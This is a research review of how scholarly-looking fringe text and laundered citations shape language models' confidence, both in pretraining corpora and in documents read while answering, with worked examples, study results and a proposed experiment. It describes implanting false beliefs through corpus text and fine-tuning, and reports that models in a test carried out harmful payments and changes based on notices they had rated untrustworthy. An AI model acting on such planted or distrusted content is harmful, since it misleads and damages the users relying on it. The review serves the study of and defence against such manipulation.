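A model's predictions depend on the style of the preceding text, so fringe articles that look scholarly can have a large effect. Suppose a corpus contains 20 medical summaries that discuss magnetised water, two of which claim it works as a cure. After the opening of such a summary, the best probability for that claim is 0.10. Twenty fringe articles in the same style would raise it to 22/40, or 0.55. Among 2,000 forum posts, half of them by believers, 20 more posts by believers would raise it only from 0.50 to 0.505. Medical researchers rarely write about fringe remedies, so a few articles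 can make up most of the scholarly text on one, or all of it if nobody has written a rebuttal.

Real models only approximate these shares, but they come close in controlled tests. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, half of the solutions in some mathematics corpora were correct and half followed one consistent false rule. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution between 49.3% and 50.7% of the two solutions' combined probability. When 60% of the solutions were false, the model preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% when 80% were false.

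Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) report a similar result in *Where Knowledge Collides*, using text more like an encyclopaedia's. They trained four models on short biographies of invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university they attended. In models trained on both versions, uncertainty about the next word rose in the last few layers as probability moved to the competing answer, whereas in models trained on only one version it kept falling towards zero. Lower confidence is the right response here, since a model that is 50% sure of each version will be right half the time. Contradictions in the corpus therefore protect calibration to some extent, and fringe claims that nobody has contradicted are the greater danger.

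### Calibrated on average, wrong about both groups

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 scholarly statements, of which 950 are true. Later reviews and textbooks in the corpus show which ones held up, so a model can learn how often statements in this style are true and assign each one 95% confidence. Fringe authors then add 100 false statements in the same style. The share of true statements falls to 950 of 1,100, and a model that can't distinguish the two groups assigns every statement 86.4% confidence.

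| Statements | Number | Share true | Model's confidence | Error in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 1,000 | 95% | 86.4% | 8.6 points too low |
| Added | 100 | 0% | 86.4% | 86.4 points too high |
| All | 1,100 | 86.4% | 86.4% | None |

The overall calibration error is zero because a small error on many statements cancels a large error on a few. Measuring the gap separately in each group and then averaging over all the statements would give 0.157.

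A model is calibrated within groups if its confidence is right in every group *g* as well as overall:

$$P(\text{right}\mid \text{confidence}=p,\ \text{group}=g)=p$$

Ordinary calibration omits the condition on *g*. An evaluator has to be able to identify the groups without knowing the answers, since any model is overconfident on the questions it gets wrong. Groups could be defined by the type of source behind a claim or by the result of checking its references.

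Training pushes a model to separate the groups if it can. In the example, a model with 86.4% confidence in every statement has an average log loss of 0.398 per statement. Giving the honest statements 95% and the added ones 0% would reduce it to 0.180. Learning any difference in wording that reveals the fringe statements therefore lowers the loss. A fringe author who copies the references and tone of honest work removes some of those differences, perhaps without intending to.

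Pretraining may do little to correct a model's confidence on subjects that make up a small part of its text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions it answered with 70% confidence, lowering the probability of those answers would reduce its loss, so training should remove the gap as long as the correction is easy to learn. But the paper defines calibration relative to a particular set of questions, and the argument covers a single test set only if the set's subject makes up a reasonable part of the pretraining text. Fringe medicine with respectable references is a tiny part, so correcting the model's confidence there would hardly change the total loss.

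### False statements from a corpus without errors

Even perfect training text would not prevent a calibrated model from producing falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the corpus is a good estimate of how much the corpus has missed. (Statisticians use the same method to estimate how many species a survey has not yet found.) A calibrated model gives unseen statements about that much probability, but it can't know which of them are true, and false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones. Leaving out terms that are small for large corpora and plentiful false possibilities, the result is

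$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\gtrsim\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration}$$

If half of the lunch posts in a corpus report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

The proof assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the average one. According to *Innovation* (2026), a version with weaker assumptions gives no bound when the corpus is too large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it.

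Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts, to answers of "I don't know" and to other kinds of error. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability exceeds 1/|*E*|, where *E* is the set of plausible false statements. The classifier's test consists half of true statements from the training distribution and half of random false ones. If it gets a share *m* of them wrong, and *V* is the set of valid statements, then without prompts the model's own error rate satisfies

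$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability those statements have in the training text. With *m* = 0.2, |*V*|/|*E*| = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, at least 37% of the model's output is false. Training on log loss keeps δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large.

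These theorems concern a different problem from laundered citations. They again assume error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues mention "garbage in, garbage out" only as a further cause of errors, which they don't treat formally. The errors they analyze involve facts that are too rare to learn, whereas supporters of a fringe claim may repeat it hundreds of times. δ measures how far the model differs from its training text, not from the world. If 1% of the corpus asserts a false cure and 1% of the model's output does too, the cure adds nothing to δ.

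Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help a model's score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. This would discourage wild guesses, but it wouldn't help with the 1,100 statements. The model would endorse none of them at a threshold of 90% and all of them at 80%. No threshold separates the honest statements from the added ones, because the model is equally confident in both.

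### Later training usually makes models overconfident

All of this concerns base models, which have only been pretrained. People mostly use models trained further to follow instructions, and this later training often damages calibration. The best-known early evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which show that on multiple-choice questions the model was well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning.

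*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on the MMLU exam. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it raised expected calibration error by an average of 0.131. The increase in error ranged from 0.022 for the largest Llama model to 0.322 for the smallest Gemma. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 0.027 to the error. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, by 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

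Questions that require recalling a name or a fact produce larger changes. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave about 22,000 such questions to five pairs of models. They measured confidence as the average token probability of each answer and counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, base → later | Calibration error, base → later | Confident errors, base → later |
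| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

Accuracy fell here but rose on the multiple-choice exam. The base models' prompts included example questions and answers, while the other models' prompts used the chat format, so the prompts may explain part of the change. But calibration worsened in both studies, and in all eleven comparisons. These open models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the numbers don't indicate how well calibrated those systems are.

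It is less clear which stage of later training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues expect training on example answers to preserve calibration, because it also uses log loss, and expect training on ratings to break it. They found roughly this in one family of Mistral models, where the version trained on examples stayed fairly well calibrated but the version then trained on preferences between answers did not. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning, regardless of the instruction dataset. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct token slightly below 100%, reduced the problem with almost no loss of accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that writing out reasoning before the answer harmed calibration on mathematics questions, making base models underconfident.

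Later training can also repair calibration. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways of training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence. One used the consistency of the model's repeated answers as the target, and the other first adjusted that figure to match how often such answers were right. The adjustment lowered calibration error by 0.27 but did not significantly change how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It would therefore not help with the 1,100 statements, where average confidence is already correct but the model has no way to tell the groups apart.

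Later training could either lower a model's confidence in fringe claims or raise it. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces some errors learned from the corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It is less likely to correct obscure claims, and Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were concentrated on less well-known subjects. A base model that gave the magnetised-water cure a probability of 0.55 might assert it almost without doubt after later training. Nobody seems to have tested this with claims that models learned from badly referenced text.

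### Educational filtering and confidence

Filters could affect confidence too, since they determine which texts a model learns from. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference works. The web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, the *DataComp-LM* corpus or RefinedWeb, which has only light quality filtering. The table shows how results after pretraining changed when FineWeb-Edu replaced RefinedWeb. "Alignment" is the correlation between a model's accuracy and its average confidence across the benchmarks in a category.

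| Category | Accuracy, 240M (points) | Alignment, 240M | Accuracy, 1B (points) | Alignment, 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense | −0.9 | −0.15 | −0.7 | −0.04 |
| Science | +2.1 | −0.14 | +2.5 | −0.03 |
| Inference between sentences | +5.0 | −0.80 | −4.4 | +0.16 |
| Word and sentence meaning | +1.0 | +0.13 | −1.3 | −0.06 |

On inference tasks, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, the educational filter's effects reversed with model size. At 240 million parameters, the filter raised accuracy, but alignment fell from 0.68 to −0.12. At 1 billion, accuracy fell and alignment rose slightly. A developer who chose a filter by testing small models could therefore be misled about both accuracy and alignment. On science questions, the filter improved accuracy at both sizes and reduced alignment only slightly.

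The reversal is uncertain because the inference category has only four benchmarks, and a correlation across four points can vary widely by chance. The mixtures with FineWeb-Edu also used a different source of code from those with RefinedWeb. The *DataComp-LM* mixtures used the same code as the FineWeb-Edu ones, which makes them a better comparison. Compared with DataComp-LM, FineWeb-Edu's alignment on inference was still much lower at 240 million parameters (−0.12 against 0.54), but at 1 billion it was slightly lower rather than higher (−0.10 against 0.01). So the code probably doesn't explain the large drop in the smaller model, but it may explain the improvement in the larger one.

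A model can also have perfect alignment and still be poorly calibrated. If its accuracies on four benchmarks were 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% and its confidences were 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the correlation would be 1, but the model would be 30 points overconfident on every benchmark. The study is evidence that the choice of filter can change how confidence relates to accuracy, but it did not vary references or false claims.

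### The missing experiment

An experiment on laundered citations would need corpora that differ only in their references. Two existing studies provide most of the design. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared training on false text with training on matched truthful text in eight models. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on text that was, for example, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% false.

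Researchers could start with 500 obscure false claims that experts have checked, and write several articles about each. They would then prepare three corpora:

- **Truthful control**, in which the articles state the correct version of each claim.
- **False without references**, in which the articles state the false version and neutral text of equal length takes the place of the references.
- **False with laundered citations**, in which the same articles cite real works that don't support the claim.

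All three would also contain the same honest articles on other subjects, half of them with sound references and half without. The false shares tested should include one closer to that of a real corpus, such as 1%, as well as the higher values. Some copies should name the cited journal before the claim and others after it, because the tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used had less effect when they came last.

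The researchers would continue pretraining a copy of a base model on each corpus, measure its confidence, then give every copy the same instruction tuning and measure again. They would use identical prompts and record both token probabilities and stated confidence. At least two model sizes seem necessary, because the results of Fan and colleagues changed with size. The researchers would also need to test more than direct questions. In Tian and Rizoiu's study, models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time when asked directly, but in a game that depended on the same facts, false training raised the corresponding choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the truthful controls.

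The scores should be separate for each type of source.

| Questions about | Sign that laundered citations affect calibration |
| --- | --- |
| False claims | Confidence rises more with laundered citations than with neutral text |
| Honest articles with references | Confidence falls further below accuracy than it does with neutral text |
| Honest articles without references | Little or no change |
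| Subjects in none of the articles | Little or no change |

If the standard deviation of confidence across claims is 30 points, testing 500 claims would give a standard error of about 2 points for the difference between two corpora. The researchers could then detect an effect of 5 points, but they would have to repeat the training several times to rule out chance differences between runs.

A rise in the first row alone would mean that references make false claims more convincing to a model without making honest work less credible. If the second row changed as well, the model would have learned to trust references less in general, as in the example of the 1,100 statements. If neither row changed, Slocum and colleagues' finding about famous names would extend to reference lists, and curators would have more reason to worry about the amount of fringe text than about its citations.

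## Do models trust well-referenced falsehoods that they read while answering?

A chatbot can repeat the claim that magnetised water is a cure, even if it didn't learn it in training, when a search system fetches the article or a user pastes it in. The model then reads the claim and its six references along with the question. Most experiments on models that read a text while answering record which answer the model gives rather than its confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration.

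### References and disputed questions

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein tested references directly. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find pages on both sides. Their main dataset has 238 questions and 2,208 passages with an average length of 365 words. In each trial, a model read one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and then had to answer the question. A passage's win-rate is the share of trials in which the model sided with it. For a passage *p*<sub>yes</sub> on question *q*,

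$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}},q)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_{q,\text{no}}}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}},p,q)=\text{yes}]\bigr]$$

where *P*<sub>*q*,no</sub> is the set of opposing passages, *f* is the model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. Suppose the magnetised-water article meets five sceptical pages, once in each order. If the model answers "yes" in six of the ten trials, the article's win-rate is 60%.

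Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the passages supporting "yes" and measured how the win-rates changed. Compared with a baseline edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had a neutral or negative effect. Adding an opening line to say that the text was about the question raised the win-rate substantially, although the line provided no evidence. Among the unedited passages, similarity to the question also predicted the win-rate for every model except GPT-4.

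This is the most direct evidence that references do little to persuade a model, but it comes from 2023 models such as LLaMA-2 Chat and Claude Instant. The instructions also limited them to the given text, to keep their prior opinions out of the comparison. A chatbot without that instruction could reject the magnetised-water article based on what it learned about migraine in training. Because the questions were disputed, a high win-rate did not necessarily mean the models had made a mistake.

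### Models as judges

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues attached invented references to one of two answers, and models judging other models' answers often switched their preference to the answer with references. Researchers call this authority bias.

The difference between the two tasks may explain the conflict. Wan's models had to determine what was true about aspartame, while a judge has to choose the better answer, and people generally consider references part of a good answer. A judge that can't look up the references can only give credit for their presence. If so, authority bias matters less when a chatbot answers questions than when developers use models as graders. One such grader is the Llama model whose ratings were used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier, though it was prompted to rate educational value, and nobody seems to have tested it with invented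 references.

### The SMeL Test

A reader can also judge a document by its source. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, but Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) made them the main clue in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy). They generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. The least reliable was a rambling, conspiratorial text with no named source. Each prompt also contained irrelevant web pages and a warning to disregard untrustworthy sources.

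The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different numbers, and the model should report the reliable one. In the third, the model should write a summary without using the unreliable document. The table gives error rates for the conspiratorial texts. For the second and third tasks, the rates are averages over pairings with *Britannica*, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia.

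| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore a dubious source | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Resolve a contradiction | 35% | 14% | 4% | 11% | 5% |
| Leave it out of a summary | 47% | 28% | 28% | 43% | 9% |

The last three models, which write out reasoning before they answer, did much better than the others when two documents disagreed. (Most of o3's 11% error rate comes from the pairing with Wikipedia, where its error rate was 28%.) o4-mini could evidently tell the sources apart, since it chose the reliable number 96% of the time, but it almost always repeated the conspiratorial text when nothing contradicted it. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the first task, repeated 71% of the numbers it read in fan fiction.

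When asked, all the models could identify the better sources, but they failed to apply this knowledge. Gemini's reasoning while planning one summary included a note that fan fiction is not a factual source, yet the finished summary included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the second task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable website. They inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of somebody's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, compared with an average of 20% for the generated documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 24%, compared with 9%. Gemini answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, which accounted for most of its errors. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because both were written as news. A fringe article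 that imitates a medical journal could cause the same difficulty.

The test shows that models give weight to a document's address and style when they have an alternative. It did not vary references, so the result may not extend to reference lists.

### False advice in hospital notes

A medical claim can look authoritative because of where it appears, even without a reference. In 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a large test of this in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The Lancet's commentary on the study, *Large language models and misinformation*, reports that it covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The models read real hospital discharge notes into which physicians had inserted one false recommendation, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. In the neutral prompt, the researchers asked the model to identify false or fabricated medical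 information.

According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the language models tested accepted false information in about 32% of cases overall, but in almost 47% when it appeared in discharge notes and 9% when it appeared in Reddit posts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted an altered note advising patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk.

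Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The difference between notes and posts supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the two contained different claims. The Reddit myths were common, so the models had probably trained on rebuttals of many of them, but few people have written rebuttals of the advice in the notes, such as drinking cold milk for a bleeding esophagus. The clinical scenarios are also evidence against a simple effect of style. Physicians wrote them to be realistic, yet the models accepted relatively few of their false claims, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a detailed summary of the study. To isolate the effect of setting, the researchers would have had to put the same false advice into both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

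The study's other comparison comes closer to this, because it kept the content the same and changed the prompt. Ten versions of each prompt argued for the claim, each using a different fallacy. Most lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. An appeal to popularity had the largest effect, reducing acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth. Only an appeal to authority and a "slippery slope" argument raised acceptance overall. The appeal to authority raised it for the discharge notes and the clinical scenarios but made no material difference for the Reddit posts.

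In this experiment, the claim of authority came from the user. In the example Reuters quotes, the user claims to be a senior clinician and endorses the recommendation before asking whether it is correct. A model that agrees may be deferring to the user, which is a different weakness from believing a citation. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study of drug questions, found that models go along with illogical medical requests even when they have the knowledge to see the flaw. The magnetised-water article contains no such personal claim, so its references might have a smaller effect or none.

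Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted false claims more than 45% of the time on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted them less than 25% of the time. GPT-4o was the least susceptible. Models specially trained for medicine did consistently worse than general ones, so a hospital can't assume that a medical model will be better at rejecting false medical text.

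### Bixonimania

Controlled tests have to supply the documents that the model reads. Bixonimania, an invented eye disease that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens, shows what can happen when chatbots find false documents on the open web or learn from them. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created it to show her students how text from the internet ends up in a chatbot's answers.

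In early 2024, her team published two blog posts about bixonimania, a made-up disease, and then two preprints. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, went online on 26 April. *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May and reported a randomised trial with impressive statistics. The authors' names were also made up, and the lead author's translates roughly as "lying loser".

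The team planted many warnings. The second preprint's title includes "an r-BS design", and its methods section describes the participants as "made-up individuals". Their skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale were letters, including Q to Z, whereas the real scale runs from I to VI. The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which covers green to red. Funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up.

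The reference list, by contrast, looks ordinary. Its nine entries are attributed to journals such as *Experimental Dermatology* and the *Journal of Cosmetic Dermatology*. Three have "bixonimania" in the title and are dated 2023 or 2024. These three must be invented, because nobody outside the project had heard of the disease. The preprint is therefore a real, if playful, example of laundered citation.

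Chatbots soon described bixonimania as a real disease. Smithsonian magazine, citing *Nature*, reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some prompts named the disease, and others described discoloured eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the chatbots always suggested conjunctivitis, allergies or other causes first, and reached bixonimania only after the user had ruled these out and mentioned screens.

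Three researchers at an Indian medical institute made the same mistake, citing the preprints as legitimate sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal from Springer Nature, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026), a post on a partisan blog. Osmanovic Thunström says their article described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the article after the hoax came to light. The preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it, because of "fabricated and non-authentic content".

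For a time, then, the made-up disease had a real reference in a peer-reviewed journal as well as its invented ones. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe any comparison of their answers before and after the article appeared.

### Had the chatbots learned the disease or looked it up?

Judging by the dates, at least the earliest answers probably came from web search, although Osmanovic Thunström designed the project around training and attributes the result to the use of Common Crawl's archive to build models. Heilig notes in *Bixonimania & Co* that on 27 April 2024, Perplexity, a chatbot that answers from web searches, described how common the disease was. The first preprint had been online for one day. Developers need months to collect text, train a model and release it, so Perplexity almost certainly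 found the preprint or one of the blog posts by searching. Copilot also searches the web, and its answer dates from the same month.

Later answers are harder to explain because none of the published answers includes a record of whether the chatbot had searched. Smithsonian magazine suggests that ChatGPT might still have named the disease in 2025, when a newer model could have trained on the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time.

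A tester could have separated the two explanations by asking the same models with search switched off. A model whose training text ended before 2024 should have no information about the disease, and a newer one should connect it with blue light only if it had learned the connection in training. The tester would have to ask about invented details like this one, because a model could infer from a patient's description that the disease affects the eyes, even if its name never appeared in the training text. The test is less useful today because new corpora contain many articles explaining the hoax.

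If the models found the preprints through search, they may have missed the planted warnings because search systems often pass on only part of a page. Wan and colleagues, imitating a common design, gave their models the most relevant 512 tokens. The abstract of the second preprint contains the trial's results but none of the jokes about made-up people or Sideshow Bob. A model that received only the abstract would have had to notice the wavelengths or the skin types, which is much harder than spotting the problems in the whole paper. Neither the warnings nor the references at the end would have affected its judgment.

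The case doesn't show that references persuaded the chatbots, because the blog posts spread the claim too and there was no version of the preprints without references for comparison. It probably mattered more that every page about bixonimania was part of the hoax. The chatbots faced a real-life version of the SMeL Test's first task, in which no reliable document contradicts the false one. A user who typed the name also supplied a false premise, and according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, a single misleading phrase in a prompt can produce a confident wrong answer.

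### Going along with a claim and believing it

A model can repeat a false claim from a document without treating it as true in any deeper sense. Sutradhar and Roger examined this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026). They placed a false fact in a marked field at the start of the prompt, then gave the model questions and tasks that depended on it. One such fact was that New York is in the Himalayas and is the capital of Canada.

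In one comparison, the open model Qwen3-8B went along with the false fact in 30% of its responses. In most of these it named the prompt as its source, with phrases such as "the provided facts state", and it did not in only 8% of all responses. Naming the source helps because readers are more likely to check the article when an answer begins "according to this article".

Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model. They fitted a linear map that translates the activations in its middle layers into words, and counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. With a false fact in the prompt, these words appeared much more often than with no fact at all. The model therefore seems to have registered the falsehood. For part of this test, however, it was processing text that another version of the model had written, since it seldom endorsed the facts by itself. (A check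 on the prompt alone gave similar results.)

Training can remove this distance. The researchers fine-tuned the model on documents that assumed many different false facts, with the relevant fact stated before each document. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the share of responses that asserted the false fact without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9% to 86% with 10,000 training facts. The internal signs of falsity largely disappeared. Even then, the model gave up the belief under pushback more often than when it had been trained on documents about that single fact. The experiment used bare statements rather than articles with references, and models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, so a larger model reading a scholarly page could behave differently.

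Doubt is of limited use if the model acts on the claim anyway. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices about payments, passwords, schedules and procedures, along with simulated tools for making payments or changing a calendar. The model rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7 before the user asked it to do what the notice required. Another version of the test left out the rating.

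| Model | Harmful action, no rating | Harmful action, after rating | Harmful action on notices rated 3 or lower | Correct action on genuine notices, after rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

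All five models acted on many notices that they had just called untrustworthy. They did so partly out of obedience to the user, since harmful actions on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27% when the user only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately. Making the notices look more like scams lowered their credibility ratings by almost one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. If references work like other signs of credibility, adding them to a false notice might raise its rating without much changing what the model does.

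The type of notice mattered too. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false request for passwords or payments but carried out 48% of the false changes to schedules and procedures, even though it had rated their credibility at only 1.7 on average. It could not check these changes, and following a user's instruction about a meeting room looks harmless.

Asking for a credibility rating reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. This is an easy precaution, but an experiment that begins by asking about credibility will therefore make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use. A simple warning about misinformation reduced harmful actions by Gemini-3.6-Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%, so much of the protection came from general caution rather than better judgement.

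### What decides whether a false document wins

Several of these results only appear to conflict. The models that Wan and colleagues tested ignored signs of quality, while those in Ahdritz and Kleiman's SMeL Test often chose the reliable source. But the SMeL Test supplied web addresses, warned about bad sources, and included models that reason before answering. Wan and colleagues did none of this. A chatbot that sees addresses may therefore trust the magnetised-water article less on an unknown website than on a preprint server, whatever the article cites.

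Contrary evidence probably matters more than any of these signs. o4-mini's errors on conspiratorial texts fell from nearly 100% to 4% when the prompt included a reliable alternative. Contrary evidence can also come from training, which would help explain why Omar's models rejected most Reddit myths. A model has neither kind of protection against fringe claims that mainstream researchers have never rebutted. For such a claim, a search system that looks only for pages resembling the user's question is likely to return well-referenced pages that support the claim and none that dispute it.

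Respectable names also made no difference in Slocum's training experiments, where all the documents agreed. Implanting a belief in those experiments typically took thousands of documents, but during a search one page can be enough if it is the only one on its subject.

There is still little evidence on the effect of references themselves. Wan and colleagues tested them with models that are now about three years old, and the only fairly recent model in the later studies is Gemini-3.6-Flash, which is fast and inexpensive. The strongest systems of late 2026 can open a cited paper and compare it with the sentence that cites it. A model that does this could trust a document less, not more, when it finds a citation that doesn't support the claim. A useful test would therefore give the model the same false article with no references, with invented ones, and with real ones that don't support it,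 and record whether the model looked any of them up before answering.

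## How can a curator check whether a citation supports its claim?

A curator has to consult the cited works to distinguish a sound reference from a laundered one, and training-data filters don't do this. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. These questions lead to five checks, listed in rough order of effort.

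| Check | What it requires | Form of misuse it can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the reference exist? | A search of bibliographic databases | Invented reference (E) |
| Has the journal retracted it? | A search of a list of retractions | Retracted source (D) |
| Does the cited passage support the sentence? | The text of the cited work | Source misreported (B) |
| Does the document omit the weight of evidence? | Other studies of the same question | Contrary evidence left out (C) |
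| Does the chain of citations end in data? | Several works, read one after another | Chain that leads back to no data (F) |

The letters refer to references in the magnetised-water article. None of the five checks catches reference A, the survey of how common migraine is, because the survey is sound and the sentence reports it correctly. A checker can see that the survey does not support the headline claim only by asking why the author cites it.

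### Looking up references and retractions

An existence check finds the reference list, splits each entry into authors, title, journal and year, and searches databases for a match. Current tools make many mistakes at this. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand, 33 of which had a problem, such as a wrong title or a work that could not be found.

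| Tool | Problem references flagged | Sound references flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

HalRef flagged sound references as often as problematic ones, so its warnings didn't help tell them apart in this test. The references came from only three documents, and 26 of the 33 problems were in one of them, so the exact percentages mean little. But all five tools raised many false alarms, partly because they misread PDFs and partly because no database is complete.

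Since invented references are rare, most warnings will be false. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate by Zhao and colleagues of 0.27% for PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, in 2025. The audit by Topaz and colleagues found a far lower rate, but it verified only references with an identifier, and *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that *The Lancet* has since published an erratum to it. At a rate of 0.27%, only about one in 170 references that Hallucinator flags would be invented, so a curator would need to search for the flagged ones again, more carefully. The system that Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *CiteAudit* includes this step, and searches the web and scholarly databases before it judges a reference.

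Reading the reference list is not enough. CIDRAP reports that the fake references in the biomedical audit were correctly formatted, on topic and attributed to real researchers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that the number of papers with invented references at computational linguistics conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, and that most of these papers contained only a few invented references among many proper ones. According to CERN Courier (2026), the preprint server arXiv now threatens a one-year suspension for submitting such papers.

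Systems that search before they write may make this check less important. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 references from a clinical AI tool and confirmed none as fabricated, but it did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

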